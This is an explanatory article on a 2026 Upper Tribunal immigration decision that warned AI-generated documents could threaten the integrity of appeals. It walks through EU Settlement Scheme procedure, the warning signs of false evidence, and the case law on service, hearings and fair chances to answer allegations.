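# AI-generated evidence in UK immigration appeals: the Upper Tribunal's warning of an "existential threat"

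## What the tribunal said and how an immigration appeal works

In [2026] UKUT 378 (IAC), the Upper Tribunal, the higher of the two UK tribunals that hear immigration appeals, dismissed appeals that relied on false documents. It also gave other judges guidance on suspected fraud and warned of the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to the appeal system. The decision is "reported", meaning that the tribunal selected it for publication as guidance for later cases. The account of the decision here follows *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026), which Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, published on 9 October 2026.

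The tribunal wrote that the "ability of AI models to generate material, including documents", was "capable of posing an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system". It added that this "requires particular vigilance".

By "existential threat", the tribunal meant a threat to immigration judges' ability to go on finding the truth from the evidence in front of them. This is much narrower than the meaning in most writing about AI, which is a threat to the survival of humanity. Tribunals could keep sitting and issuing decisions long after they had lost that ability, which is why the word "integrity" matters in the tribunal's sentence. The tribunal's wording is also more cautious than the headline on Rose's article. It says AI is "capable of posing" the threat, which leaves open how close the threat is.

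The warning came from five decisions in a group of ten appeals that shared signs of abuse. The judges had seen bank statements, money transfer papers, residence cards, birth and death certificates and emails that looked authentic but proved on examination not to be genuine. In the passages Rose quotes, the tribunal does not attribute any particular document to AI.

The tribunal qualified its warning in two ways. It did not wish "to deprecate the proper use of AI tools" by people conducting their own cases, because such tools could be of real help to them. It also held that suspected use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or documents on request, is "not by itself an indication of fraud". Both points matter in practice because almost all the appellants in the group (the people appealing against a Home Office refusal) had no lawyer. One person may ask ChatGPT to put a true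 account of a marriage into clear English, which is not forgery, while another may use it to help invent the marriage. A judge who notices a chatbot's style in a witness statement must therefore still decide whether the statement is true.

### The application and what it has to prove

An immigration appeal starts with an application to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, which decides who may enter the country and stay. The applications in the October decision came under the EU Settlement Scheme. The UK created the scheme at Brexit so that European citizens already living in the country could keep the right to live there, and so that certain relatives could stay with them or join them. The relatives' side of it has an older root: EU law gave rights of residence to the family members of EU citizens through the Citizens Directive of 2004, as the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2022-006405* explains.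 (Numbers of this form identify individual Upper Tribunal cases.)

A successful applicant receives either settled status, which has no time limit, or pre-settled status, which the Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme cancellation and curtailment* (2026) equates with limited leave (legal permission) to enter or remain. A relative who is still abroad can apply for a family permit to travel to the UK.

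A relative from outside Europe needs a sponsor, the person in the UK whose status the application relies on. For example, an Indian citizen who has never lived in Europe has no claim under the scheme alone, but may gain one by marrying a Bulgarian who qualifies. A problem with the sponsor's status can therefore defeat the relative's claim. The Home Office does not let someone sponsor a family member if it considers that it granted that person settled status in error, according to *IMA continues to raise concerns over EUSS status granted in error*, a November 2026 notice from the Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees these citizens' rights.

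So the applicant has to prove facts about a family, starting with kinship, to officials who have never met the family and who judge mostly from documents. According to the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-001202*, one woman, whose appeal a judge decided in October 2025, supplied evidence of a customary marriage, a divorce certificate, a child's birth certificate, a letter from the child's school and a tenancy agreement.

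Some relatives must also show dependency, meaning that they rely on the sponsor for their essential living needs. The usual proof is a record of money sent. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-000526 & UI-2026-000528*, a couple from Bangladesh had applied in December 2023 to join their daughter and her Spanish husband, who had settled status, and had submitted seven money transfer receipts. The Home Office refused them in February 2024 because it was not satisfied that they depended on him. A receipt shows at most that money moved, not that the recipients needed it or that the sender could spare it. The Home Office questioned whether the sender could spare it in *UI-2022-006405*, where the sponsor had tried to bring in eleven relatives. When asked how she could afford to on her income, she answered that her husband sent money as well, and the Home Office argued that she had produced no other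 evidence of this.

Residence is the other common issue. Many applicants need to show that they or their sponsor were living in the UK by 11pm on 31 December 2020, when the post-Brexit transition period ended. They do this with bank statements, utility bills and tax records, and a single document can decide the case. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2024-004738*, the first judge had accepted the Home Office's case against a statement from Monese, an online account provider, but not its case against the applicant's utility bills. The judge upheld the refusal on "suitability" grounds because of the Monese statement, without considering whether the applicant met the scheme's other conditions. The applicant appealed again, arguing that the judge lacked sufficient evidence or had not given adequate reasons.

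### Refusal and the first appeal

A refusal under the scheme normally carries a right of appeal, but a rejection of the application as invalid may not, and small matters of timing can determine which decision an applicant receives. The appellant in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-000120* made four applications between August 2023 and May 2024. The Home Office rejected the fourth as invalid because he had not shown that he applied within three months of his latest arrival in the UK, and he could not appeal that decision. Four weeks later it refused his third application, and he could appeal that refusal.

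The appeal goes to the First-tier Tribunal, whose judges are independent of the Home Office and decide the facts. The Home Office is the respondent, or opposing party. On questions such as whether a marriage exists, the appellant has the burden of proof, which means they lose on a disputed fact if the evidence doesn't prove it. The government plans to move asylum appeals to a new body, according to the International Bar Association's *Immigration*.

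That burden can be easier to meet when the Home Office produces no evidence of its own. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2025-005917*, the Home Office disputed that a man was his sponsor's husband. The First-tier judge noted that the man had to prove the marriage, but also that the Home Office had produced no evidence against it, and allowed the appeal. The Home Office then challenged the decision.

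Documents enter the process at two main points. The applicant sends some with the application, and the Home Office can examine those before it decides. After a refusal, each side prepares a bundle, the file of documents on which it relies. Appellants can use their bundle to fill gaps identified in the refusal letter, either with genuine documents, such as a certificate that took months to obtain from a foreign registry, or with forgeries. Either way, the Home Office has not seen the new documents and needs time to examine them.

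Tribunals try to provide that time by setting deadlines. A Practice Direction, a set of standing procedural instructions from the judiciary, requires evidence five days before a hearing. In an asylum case described in the Solicitors Journal's *IK v Home Secretary*, a firm of representatives uploaded its bundle on the morning of a hearing in November 2025, and the judge had to adjourn. Even five days is a short time to check a foreign birth certificate with the office that issued it.

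### On the papers or at a hearing

The First-tier Tribunal can decide an appeal at a hearing or by paper determination. At a hearing, the appellant and the sponsor give evidence, and the Home Office's representative can question them. In a paper determination, the judge decides from the two bundles without seeing anyone.

Appellants can ask for a paper determination, and there are innocent reasons to do so. It spares someone without a lawyer the strain of a hearing, and in a simple case the documents may be enough to decide the appeal. Ivan Khomych, whose claim under the scheme depended largely on tax records, asked for a decision on the papers, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Ivan Khomych v Home Office*. The tribunal directed the Home Office to review the case, which it did in January 2025. Khomych had the chance to respond but did not. A notice of an in-person hearing later appeared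 on the tribunal's case management system, four months late, and it was unclear whether it had ever reached him. The judge decided the appeal in his absence and dismissed it because of the gaps in his tax records.

A paper determination is a poor way to settle an accusation of dishonesty, though, because no one can question the people involved. If a couple say that they live together, a representative at a hearing can ask each of them the same things about their home and compare the answers. On paper there is only the statement, which the appellant, a lawyer or a chatbot may have drafted. Deciding a case this way can also be unfair to the appellant. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-001722*, the Home Office had accused an unrepresented appellant of using a false identity and false Portuguese documents. Before the decision came out, the appellant asked for an oral hearing, but the First-tier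 Tribunal still decided the case on the papers. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal accepted a concession that this had been unfair.

### Filing and service

Much of the trouble in the October decision comes from two procedural steps that sound alike, filing and service. Filing a document means giving it to the tribunal, and serving it means formally giving it to the other party. An appellant who emails a bank statement only to the tribunal has filed it but not served it, so the judge's file will contain a document that the Home Office does not know exists.

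The judge may not notice that the Home Office never received the statement, because it sits in the bundle with the other papers and does not show who else has a copy. If the Home Office has filed no objection, the judge may assume that it has looked at the evidence and has nothing to say about it. According to Rose, the Upper Tribunal found that appeals often succeeded because the First-tier judge did not know that the appellant's evidence had never reached the Home Office. The tribunal saw steps to deny the Home Office a chance to examine the evidence as the overarching feature of the cases. The material often arrived at the last minute, before a hearing or a paper determination.

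Service matters because the judge depends on the parties to test the evidence. The Home Office can compare a document with earlier applications, ask the bank or registry named on it whether it is real, and prepare questions for a hearing. A First-tier judge alone with a bundle can do little of this. If a forged document goes only to the judge, the one party with both the means and a reason to check it does not see it, so the forgery need not be especially good to go undetected.

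The timetable in a paper case can leave little time to respond to evidence, even when everyone follows it. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004804*, the First-tier Tribunal sent directions to both sides on 5 March 2025, and the Home Office served its bundle on 18 March. The appellant had until 15 April to serve his own, but the tribunal had listed the paper appeal for that same day. If he had served his bundle then, the Home Office would have had no time to respond.

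Appellants can also lose out when documents are not properly served. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2025-002124*, the appellant said that he had never received the Home Office's bundle and that the judge had not considered his own, which he said included evidence of his dependency. He wrote to the tribunal twice in February 2025. The tribunal referred him to the Home Office, which declined to help because his email address did not match its records.

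### The appeal to the Upper Tribunal

The losing side can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only with permission, and it must identify an error of law. Disagreeing with the judge's view of the facts is not enough. The Upper Tribunal acknowledges in *UI-2026-000174* that the higher courts have repeatedly reminded it to respect the First-tier Tribunal's expertise. Right to Remain, which publishes guidance for migrants, gives examples of errors of law: a judge applied the wrong legal test, ignored important evidence, or used evidence that should not have been used. A First-tier judge can grant permission. If that judge refuses, the losing side can ask the Upper Tribunal itself for permission.

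The Upper Tribunal then works in two steps. It first decides whether the First-tier judge made an error of law that matters. If so, it can set the decision aside and either send the case back or decide it afresh, which lawyers call remaking. The two steps can be months apart. In *UI-2025-002156*, the error of law hearing took place in July 2025 and the remaking hearing in November.

Even then, a party may try to submit new documents. At that November hearing, the appellant's side tried to submit a death certificate for his partner, who had also been his sponsor, along with medical letters, and the Home Office objected. The Upper Tribunal often gives directions meant to prevent this. In *UI-2022-006609*, anyone with late evidence had to apply for permission, explain the delay, name the person responsible and say why the evidence mattered. Witnesses in the UK had to attend in person and could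 not rely on a written statement alone.

The Court of Appeal, which sits above the Upper Tribunal, confirmed in March 2026 that someone who fails to raise a point before the First-tier Tribunal ordinarily cannot rely on it later, according to the Solicitors Journal's *AL v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Applied without exception, that rule would benefit an appellant who kept a document from the Home Office, because the Home Office cannot dispute a document it does not know about. The Home Office can instead challenge the procedure. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-005686*, a First-tier judge had allowed the appeal of an Indian woman married to a Bulgarian sponsor. The Home Office sought permission to appeal on the ground that the judge had let her rely on evidence it had never received, and another First-tier judge granted permission in November 2025.

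## The warning signs in the ten appeals

All ten appeals showed what the Upper Tribunal called "certain characteristics indicative of abuse of the immigration appeal system". The tribunal decided five of them in October and dismissed all five, leaving the Home Office's refusals in place. Rose reports that the applicants had typically claimed to be relatives of European citizens with settled status or limited leave in the UK. He does not say which family tie each appellant claimed or who relied on which document. He describes four warning signs across the group: documents that turned out to be false, evidence that never reached the Home Office, odd or shared email addresses, and attempts to postpone or abandon the appeal once the tribunal wanted to question the appellant.

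Honest appellants can show these signs too. The ten appeals don't show how often that happens, because the tribunal looked only at appeals that had the signs. This limits what a judge can infer from one of them in a new case. If most people without lawyers file their evidence late, for example, late filing does little to distinguish forgers from other appellants.

### How one such appeal unfolded

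A separate, unreported decision from March 2026, *UI-2025-005917*, gives details of the appeal in which a First-tier judge accepted a disputed marriage and the Home Office then challenged the decision. The Upper Tribunal names the husband as Behar Gjini, an Albanian who applied in September 2024 as the spouse of a Bulgarian woman, Hristina Vanchova. The Home Office refused his application that November. Its records showed that Vanchova had sponsored a different husband in December 2023 and had given March 2023 as the date of that marriage.

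Gjini asked for a decision on the papers. The tribunal ordered a hearing instead because of the issues in the case, and he did not attend. In a letter that arrived on the morning of the hearing, in September 2025, Vanchova said their child was unwell and invited the judge to decide on the evidence already submitted. That evidence included a 45-page bundle that the Home Office's representative had never seen. In it, Vanchova accounted for the other husband by saying that she had lost her passport in Leicester in February 2023 and that a stranger must have used her details. The judge believed her, and also relied on evidence that the couple had a child and a house together and that Vanchova had supported Gjini financially since his return to Albania.

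The Home Office received the bundle at that hearing and could finally check it. The Upper Tribunal accepted its results on five items.

| Item in the bundle | What it was meant to prove | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a lost passport, February 2023 | A stranger could have used Vanchova's identity | The "Report My Loss" system had no record of it |
| Email to the Home Office, January 2024 | Vanchova had raised the possible misuse of her passport | The Home Office created the receiving mailbox in 2025 |
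| Land Registry document | The couple had bought a house for £82,500 in December 2021 | The house was last sold in October 2015, for £218,000 |
| Lloyds Bank statements | Vanchova held an account there | She had no account with the bank, or the account number was invalid |
| Bulgarian birth certificate, November 2024 | The couple had a child | At least three unrelated applications contained what appeared to be the same certificate with different details |

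The email is the clearest of these, since nobody could have written in January 2024 to an address that did not exist until the following year. The email and the lost-passport report also addressed the specific objection in the refusal letter, that Vanchova already had a husband. The birth certificate gave a date of birth two weeks after the refusal, so it cannot have been part of the original application. Whoever assembled this bundle seems to have used the refusal as a list of gaps to fill. Honest appellants also respond to the reasons for refusal, so a bundle that does this proves nothing until somebody checks its contents.

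Neither Gjini nor Vanchova responded to the findings or came to the Upper Tribunal hearing. The tribunal found all five items false and dismissed Gjini's appeal.

### Documents that look authentic

An authentic appearance is a poor warning sign, because genuine documents have it too. In the ten appeals, the tribunal found the documents not to be genuine "on examination and without explanation", meaning that a check turned up a mismatch and nobody accounted for it.

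Mismatches involving bank statements are usually between the statement and the bank's own records. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2023-000757*, the sponsor had an account with Wise, a money transfer company, but the statements in evidence did not match Wise's records. The First-tier judge thought that the sponsor could have obtained fresh copies from Wise or asked it to explain the difference. The appellants replied that a supplementary bundle, which the judge had not considered, showed the documents were genuine. Such a mismatch suggests that someone changed the figures on a real statement, which is harder to spot than an invented account because the name and account number are correct.

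Banks can also make mistakes, and a customer has little power to make them admit it. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2023-002271*, contesting the Home Office's position would have required Monzo, an online bank, to investigate further or concede an error. The Home Office's representative in that case accepted that applicants for settled status do not have to supply bank statements, but said someone might submit false documents even where the application does not need them. If so, an applicant who truthfully claims to have lived in the UK may still have submitted a false statement.

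Transfer records are supposed to show that a relative abroad depends on the sponsor's money. According to the Upper Tribunal, the Home Office argued at the hearing in *UI-2022-006405*, the case of the sponsor with eleven relatives, that its verification process had shown the money transfer receipts were not authentic. A false receipt suggests that no one sent the money. But the sponsor may have sent cash home with a traveller and had a receipt made because there was none. The relative might then really be dependent, although the sponsor would still have submitted a false document.

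Certificates raise a different difficulty because the records that could confirm them are often in another country. The Home Office refused the applicants in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2023-000305 & UI-2023-000306* after checks on Pakistani birth certificates, the sponsor's marriage certificate and a death certificate for the appellants' father. It concluded that none was genuine. A local registry may have lost an entry or recorded a birth years late, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a bank's confirmation that an account number is invalid. Appellants sometimes answer a failed check with more foreign paperwork, which then needs checking too. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2024-001665*, a related appeal, the appellants' side supplied documents from a court in Pakistan that purported to settle the doubts about the birth certificates.

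Residence cards are easier to check if the Home Office issued them, because it can consult its own records. Checking a card from another European government requires an enquiry abroad. An applicant may have paid an agent for a card, believing it was real. That belief is relevant to whether the applicant was dishonest, but it does not make the card valid.

Unlike the other documents, emails often serve to prove that an appellant sent something. In *UI-2025-004804*, Athzaz Ahsan, a Pakistani appellant, lost his paper appeal and complained that the First-tier judge had ignored a 177-page bundle. He said that he had emailed it on 15 April 2025, the day of the listing, and had an automatic reply confirming receipt. The First-tier judge who gave him permission to appeal noted "an issue with false emails being created" in EU Settlement Scheme appeals, and required him to show that his was genuine.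 The time on the email, 3.58pm, could have been UK or Pakistani time. Pakistan is four hours ahead in April, so the bundle might have arrived just before noon or late in the afternoon, when the judge might already have had the papers. Ahsan never produced the email, the automatic reply or the bundle. In February 2026 the Upper Tribunal upheld the decision against him because he had not shown that the bundle existed, but it made no finding that he had forged anything.

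The Home Office also has its own indicators for suspect documents, but matching them does not always prove a document false. According to the Upper Tribunal, the utility bills in *UI-2024-004738* had matched such indicators, yet the Home Office failed to prove them false. They were energy bills from the supplier EBICO, dated between February 2020 and February 2021.

### Evidence that never reached the Home Office

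Keeping evidence from the Home Office suggests that the appellant expects it to fail a check. For example, all five items in Gjini's bundle helped him win before the Home Office had the chance to make enquiries, and they all failed once it did.

However, the same thing can happen for many innocent reasons. Someone without a lawyer may reasonably assume that a document sent to the tribunal goes to everyone involved. A certificate from a registry abroad may take months to arrive and miss the deadline. Electronic delivery can also fail. The appellant in the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2024-001436* discovered that documents he had sent electronically, including bank statements meant to prove six years in the UK, had not arrived. After a telephone call with the Home Office, he attributed this to a technical error. An Upper Tribunal judge gave him permission to appeal, noting his assertion that he had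 not known the documents were missing.

Documents submitted late can be genuine and decisive. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-000596*, the Home Office reviewed further documents that the appellant had submitted after the tribunal found an error of law in the first decision. It then invited the tribunal to allow his appeal, which made the hearing planned for July 2025 unnecessary. His bank statements showed regular transactions in the UK going back to 2014. This appeal differs from Gjini's in what happened when the Home Office looked at the documents, and a judge who had treated their lateness as a sign of fraud would have been wrong.

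A judge can also accept an innocent explanation too readily. When Gjini's bundle was missing from the Home Office's file, the Home Office's representative suggested it had probably gone astray when the case moved from the Hatton Cross hearing centre to Birmingham. The judge took this as a reason to blame the Home Office and proceed. The Upper Tribunal later criticised the representative for speculating. If the Home Office had no record of receiving the bundle, the representative should have told the judge only that.

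The tribunal's own records can often show who sent what and when. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2023-002696 & UI-2023-002698*, one side alleged that documents had been submitted well before the First-tier decision. The judge had to have someone search the databases of HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which administers the tribunals, to find out which bundles the parties had served and when.

### Odd and shared email addresses

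In some of the ten appeals, the appellant's email address bore "no resemblance to their name". This is weak evidence on its own. An appellant who speaks little English, for example, may give the address of a son or neighbour who can read the tribunal's letters. The tribunal found stronger evidence on "closer analysis of the relevant records", which showed that different appellants or sponsors had often used the same email address for several applications, although nothing else connected them.

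Members of one family might share an email address because they use a relative's account, but that doesn't explain why strangers would share one. Most likely, somebody is either running several cases under other people's names or helping several people with their forms. The helper might be a volunteer at a community centre or an agent selling forged papers, and the address alone isn't enough to tell which. If the people sharing the address also have birth certificates made from the same template, a volunteer becomes a much less plausible explanation.

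A judge deciding a single appeal would not normally see any of this, because the file contains one appellant and one email address, and an address that appears once is not suspicious. Suppose four strangers lodge appeals months apart using the same email address, and four judges in different cities decide them. Each file is internally consistent, and the repetition comes to light only if someone searches the records by email address instead of by case number or name.

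The same was true of a postal address that several sponsors gave. A judge in *UI-2023-002696 & UI-2023-002698*, looking through the court files of similar appeals, noticed that all the sponsors appeared to live at one address in Motherwell, Scotland. No sponsor had attended in any of those cases. The Upper Tribunal said that further enquiries turned up "a significant number" of similar appeals whose sponsors also lived there. The appeals over Pakistani certificates described above belong to this cluster. Migrant workers do crowd into shared houses, so the address alone was only a reason to ask questions. The checks on the certificates showed a problem with the evidence itself.

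The Home Office can make comparisons that no judge can, because it holds the applications. That is how it knew about Vanchova's other husband and found the recycled birth certificate. But it can compare only the documents it receives, so an appellant can prevent the comparison by withholding a certificate from it. Legal Futures' *Law firm in dock for running cases using “fraudulent” documents* reported in July that similar documents across several clients are a warning sign for lawyers too. The October tribunal cited the law firm's case as a reminder that fraud also occurs where appellants have lawyers.

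Tribunals send hearing notices and decisions by email, so whoever controls the account decides whether the appellant hears about them. In a judgment of 7 May 2026, the Upper Tribunal (2026) found that a third party had been deceiving it and that the applicants named in the case did not personally know about the proceedings, although false evidence had supported their application to enter the UK. An appellant's silence may therefore mean only that the message went to someone else. Confusion over addresses can also hurt honest appellants. The Home Office declined to help one man with his missing bundle because his email address did not match its records.

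### Requests to adjourn or withdraw

The Upper Tribunal directed appellants to attend and address the allegations of false evidence. According to Rose, applications to adjourn the hearing or withdraw the appeal often followed. The timing makes these applications suspicious. An appellant who was eager for a decision until they learned they would be questioned may have been relying on avoiding questions. Such an appellant has another reason to withdraw, since the case may then end before a judge makes findings about the documents.

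Gjini's side wanted the appeal decided without an adjournment. Vanchova's letter asked the First-tier judge to go ahead without her, which also meant that nobody could question her. The Upper Tribunal was surprised that the judge had not treated the letter with more caution, and that an appellant whose relationship was in dispute would want a decision on the papers. It thought the judge should have considered adjourning so that Vanchova could attend for cross-examination, and that she could have supplied medical evidence later to support her reason for staying away.

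Illness, childcare, work and the cost of travel are all ordinary reasons to miss a hearing, and an appellant who is still abroad may need time to arrange a remote link. An honest person can usually support a request to postpone with something like a doctor's note, and will turn up on the new date. A withdrawal is harder to interpret. Some appellants withdraw because they have run out of money or realised that the law is against them, and others because they have just learned that the agent they paid supplied false papers. Not everyone accused avoids a hearing, and the Upper Tribunal noted that the appellant in *UI-2026-001722* had asked for one.

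### Whether anyone used AI

Rose reports no finding that AI produced any document in the ten appeals. The tribunal found that documents were false after checks of particular bank statements and certificates. Its warning that AI models can generate such material is a judgment about what people could do with widely available software, and it would hold even if every forger in the ten appeals had used older tools.

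The tribunal dismissed the appeals without needing to decide how the documents were produced. A judge has to decide whether a bank statement is genuine, and if the bank says that the account does not exist, it makes no difference whether someone produced the statement with a chatbot, a photo editor or a scanner. The software may also be impossible to identify, since a printed or scanned page need not carry any trace of it.

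Everything in Gjini's bundle could have been made without AI. The Upper Tribunal concluded that his birth certificate appeared to be "a recycled document that has been digitally altered", and its decision does not mention AI. Ordinary image-editing software can make such alterations, and anyone can type a false email. These tribunals were dealing with forged documents long before chatbots existed. The Home Office's submissions in *UI-2022-006405* relied on *Tanveer Ahmed*, a 2002 immigration tribunal decision whose published title includes the words "Documents unreliable and forged".

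Evidence can also involve AI without being forged. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses a First-tier appeal in which the evidence included a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. The use of ChatGPT raises the question of how much weight a judge can give the translation, which is separate from whether the witness wrote the letter or told the truth in it.

AI could change the clues that forgers leave behind. The Home Office caught Gjini's birth certificate partly because someone had used the same one at least four times. A forger who can generate a new certificate for each customer, with its own layout and wording, has no reason to reuse one, so comparing applications would reveal less. But the enquiries about the Lloyds account and the house would have produced the same results however the documents were made.

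## Making sure both sides can answer the evidence

The Home Office can expose a forgery by checking with a bank or land registry, but only if it receives the document in time. An appellant accused of forgery can explain a mismatch only if they are told about it. A judge who suspects fraud can therefore go wrong by allowing an appeal on evidence the Home Office has never seen, or by finding an appellant dishonest without giving them a chance to reply.

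Rose reports that the October decision contains detailed guidance for judges on appeals that may be fraudulent. His article concentrates on the problems that led to the guidance, and other decisions show what a judge should do about each of them. In order, the steps are:

1. Confirm that the Home Office has received the appellant's evidence.
2. Decide whether the appeal needs a hearing.
3. Direct the people whose honesty is in question to attend.
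4. Tell them what the allegation is and let them answer it.
5. Decide any request to adjourn or withdraw according to what is fair to both sides.

### Confirming service

If the Home Office does not object to a marriage certificate, a First-tier judge may take its silence as acceptance when it never received the certificate. The mistake may go unnoticed until the Home Office reads the decision and finds references to documents it does not recognise.

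Even a judge who discovers the problem may not put it right. In Behar Gjini's appeal, the judge blamed the Home Office for not having the couple's bundle and went ahead with the hearing. The judge also refused to admit two documents that the Home Office's representative had brought, and refused the representative time to take instructions on whether to ask for an adjournment, saying that "nothing could be gained from this". The judge later noted the lack of Home Office evidence in Gjini's favour, although these refusals had partly caused it.

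When the Home Office appealed, the Upper Tribunal said a party relying on documents has to make sure the other side gets them. The Home Office did not have to ask the tribunal whether Gjini had sent anything in. The judge should also have been satisfied that the important documents had been properly filed and served. At a hearing, the judge can simply ask the representative whether the Home Office has a record of receiving them. In a paper appeal there is nobody to ask, so the judge has to find proof of service in the file or write to both sides and wait for an answer.

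The Home Office can also be wrong about what it has received. It made the same complaint in *UI-2025-005686*, the appeal of the Indian woman with a Bulgarian husband, which another First-tier judge had decided on the papers. That judge had written in her decision that the Home Office had been served. The Upper Tribunal checked what the Home Office had received and when, and rejected the complaint. Some papers reach the Home Office through the tribunal itself, which must forward the notice of appeal and anything the appellant attached. A judge who simply accepted the Home Office's word could overturn the successful appeal of someone who had done everything required.

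### Deciding whether the appeal needs a hearing

Rule 25 of the First-tier Tribunal's procedure rules requires a hearing before a judge decides an appeal, with some exceptions. One is when the parties have agreed, or have not objected, to a decision without a hearing. But if the appellant has kept evidence back, the Home Office's failure to object means little, because it did not know what the judge would be reading.

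Two reported decisions explain how judges should use the rule. The first is *The Secretary of State for the Home Department v SSGA* (2023), an appeal by the Home Office. The Upper Tribunal held that the judge who decides the appeal must also decide whether to do without a hearing, and must give reasons. An earlier decision to list the case as a paper appeal does not settle the matter. The tribunal also said there should be a hearing whenever the parties dispute someone's credibility on a point that matters, and that exceptions would be "rare indeed".

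The second, the Upper Tribunal's *Ghira (R 25, AIP, Fairness)* (2025), concerned an appellant from Romania. "AIP" stands for "appellant in person", meaning someone without a lawyer. The tribunal held that the judge must ask whether a paper decision would be fair and just, even when nobody has objected to one. If the appellant has no lawyer, the judge should consider whether they have understood the main points in dispute and responded to them, and whether anything needs clearing up. An appellant may tick the box for a paper decision when they lodge the appeal, before they realise that the case will depend on whether they lied.

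*UI-2026-001722*, the case of the unrepresented man accused of using a false identity and false Portuguese documents, shows what can happen when a judge skips this step. The Home Office had cut short his pre-settled status because of the allegation. On 22 December 2025, the First-tier Tribunal allocated his appeal for a decision on the papers. On 7 January 2026, he asked for an oral hearing. Six days later, the tribunal issued its decision dismissing the appeal.

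The First-tier judge mentioned both *SSGA* and *Ghira*. But the Upper Tribunal found that the judge had not adequately explained why it was fair to decide an accusation of dishonesty without hearing from the man, and had not properly dealt with his request. At a hearing, he could have given evidence and answered the allegation directly, and the result could realistically have been different. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a different judge to hear from the beginning, and kept none of the original findings.

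The man could still lose, because the ruling did not find that his documents were genuine, and the Home Office will have the chance to prove its allegation at a new hearing. Both this decision against him and the one in Gjini's case were unfair, whether or not the documents were genuine, because one side had no chance to answer the evidence. A judge decided that this man had used a false identity before he had a chance to speak, while in Gjini's case the Home Office had no chance to check documents that turned out to be false.

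A paper decision can still be the right choice. Ivan Khomych, whose appeal failed because his tax records did not cover five years, had ignored three letters from the Home Office and two directions from the tribunal. The judge considered *SSGA* and *Ghira* and went ahead without him. According to the Solicitors Journal, the judge found no dispute about credibility that would make the case unsuitable for a decision on the papers, and saw no reason to think more time would change the outcome.

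Paper decisions save time for honest appellants as well as the tribunal, since families would wait longer if every appeal had a hearing. But that time can be lost when the case is about dishonesty. The man accused of using Portuguese documents got his decision 22 days after the tribunal allocated his appeal to be decided on the papers, but more than six months after that decision, his case had to start again.

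Hurrying can also save tribunals very little time. According to the Upper Tribunal, Athzaz Ahsan, the appellant who said he had emailed a 177-page bundle, appealed in January 2025 against a refusal from January 2020. The First-tier Tribunal still listed the paper appeal for the last day on which he could serve his evidence. After a five-year gap, giving the Home Office another week to read whatever he sent would have made little difference to anyone.

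### Directing people to attend

A judge can direct the people who know the facts to attend the hearing, as the Upper Tribunal did in the October appeals, because a hearing does little good without them. If the dispute is about a marriage, the sponsor usually needs to be there too. In Gjini's case the sponsor, Hristina Vanchova, was the person to ask about the lost passport.

Judges sometimes decide not to hear witnesses who are available. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, a First-tier judge had directed that two proposed witnesses for the appellant, known as MR, need not be called, and that the tribunal would "take note" of their statements. The judge then allowed the appeal despite expressing doubts about the claim's credibility. The Upper Tribunal held that this was an error of law, and MR challenged that ruling in the Court of Appeal.

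An appellant cannot block the case by ignoring a direction to attend, because a judge can go ahead without someone who has had proper notice if that is in the interests of justice. The Upper Tribunal had emailed notice of its hearing to Gjini and posted it to Vanchova, so the judge proceeded without them. The man in the Portuguese documents case also missed his Upper Tribunal hearing. The judge took another case first, waited until 11.52am and checked that the man had been given notice, then found in his favour.

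Proper notice is harder to establish when somebody else may control the email account. In Khomych's case, it was unclear whether a hearing notice had reached him. The judge noted that the tribunal and the Home Office had the same contact details for him, which is a useful check but doesn't prove that he read his messages. If the details differ, a judge might send the notice to both addresses before treating silence as a decision not to attend.

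### Putting the allegation to the appellant

An appellant told only that the Home Office doubts their documents may come to the hearing without knowing what they have to answer. If they are told that Lloyds Bank has no account under the number on a particular statement, they can bring a bank card, ask the bank for a letter or admit that an agent supplied the statement. Giving them that detail usually means giving them the Home Office's record of its check as well as the conclusion.

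Gjini's silence in the Upper Tribunal counted against him because the Home Office had served its reports on the documents and he had time to answer them. If he had never received the reports, the judge could not have inferred anything from his silence.

Appellants sometimes say they never got the chance to answer the evidence against them. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-001915 & UI-2025-001918*, a First-tier judge had upheld refusals based on false documents. The appellants complained that the judge had relied on their failure to attend an interview when the invitation letters had never reached them. They had signed grounds of appeal that someone else appeared to have drafted. In a case like this, the judge needs to find out whether the appellants themselves know about the accusation, because a reply in their name may have come from someone else.

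The duty also covers anything the judge finds alone. For example, a judge who is suspicious of a bank statement might look up the branch address or search online for the bank's logo. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), a disability benefit case, a First-tier panel did its own research, got an incorrect result and used it to judge the claimant's credibility. The Upper Tribunal held that it was unfair not to give the claimant a chance to comment, which might have exposed the mistake.

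### Requests to adjourn or withdraw

The decision in Gjini's case quotes the test for adjournments from *Nwaigwe*, a 2014 Upper Tribunal decision. A judge who refuses an adjournment can make a legal error by ignoring something relevant, considering something irrelevant, applying the wrong test or acting irrationally. In most cases, though, the question is whether the refusal denied someone a fair hearing. This is stricter than asking whether the judge acted reasonably, because a judge may have sensible reasons to refuse, such as a full list of cases or a long delay already, and still deprive one side of a fair hearing.

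The First-tier judge in Gjini's case had reasons of that kind. The appeal had been pending for a long time, and the Upper Tribunal agreed that the preparation for the hearing and what happened on the day were "plainly unsatisfactory". But it thought an adjournment would have helped both sides, because the Home Office could have examined the bundle and the couple could have answered the Home Office's own late documents.

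The same test applies when an appellant suspected of forgery asks for more time. An immediate refusal might shut out someone with a genuine emergency, so a judge can set a new date and clearly direct the appellant to attend. But repeated adjournments without evidence would let an appellant put off questions indefinitely, and someone already in the UK may benefit from that delay whatever the result.

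In the Upper Tribunal, a party generally needs the tribunal's consent to withdraw its case, so the judge can first ask why it wants to. If an honest appellant has run out of money, there may be little point in making them continue. The tribunal has more reason to refuse if the documents suggest that someone is deceiving it, particularly if the same person may be behind other cases.

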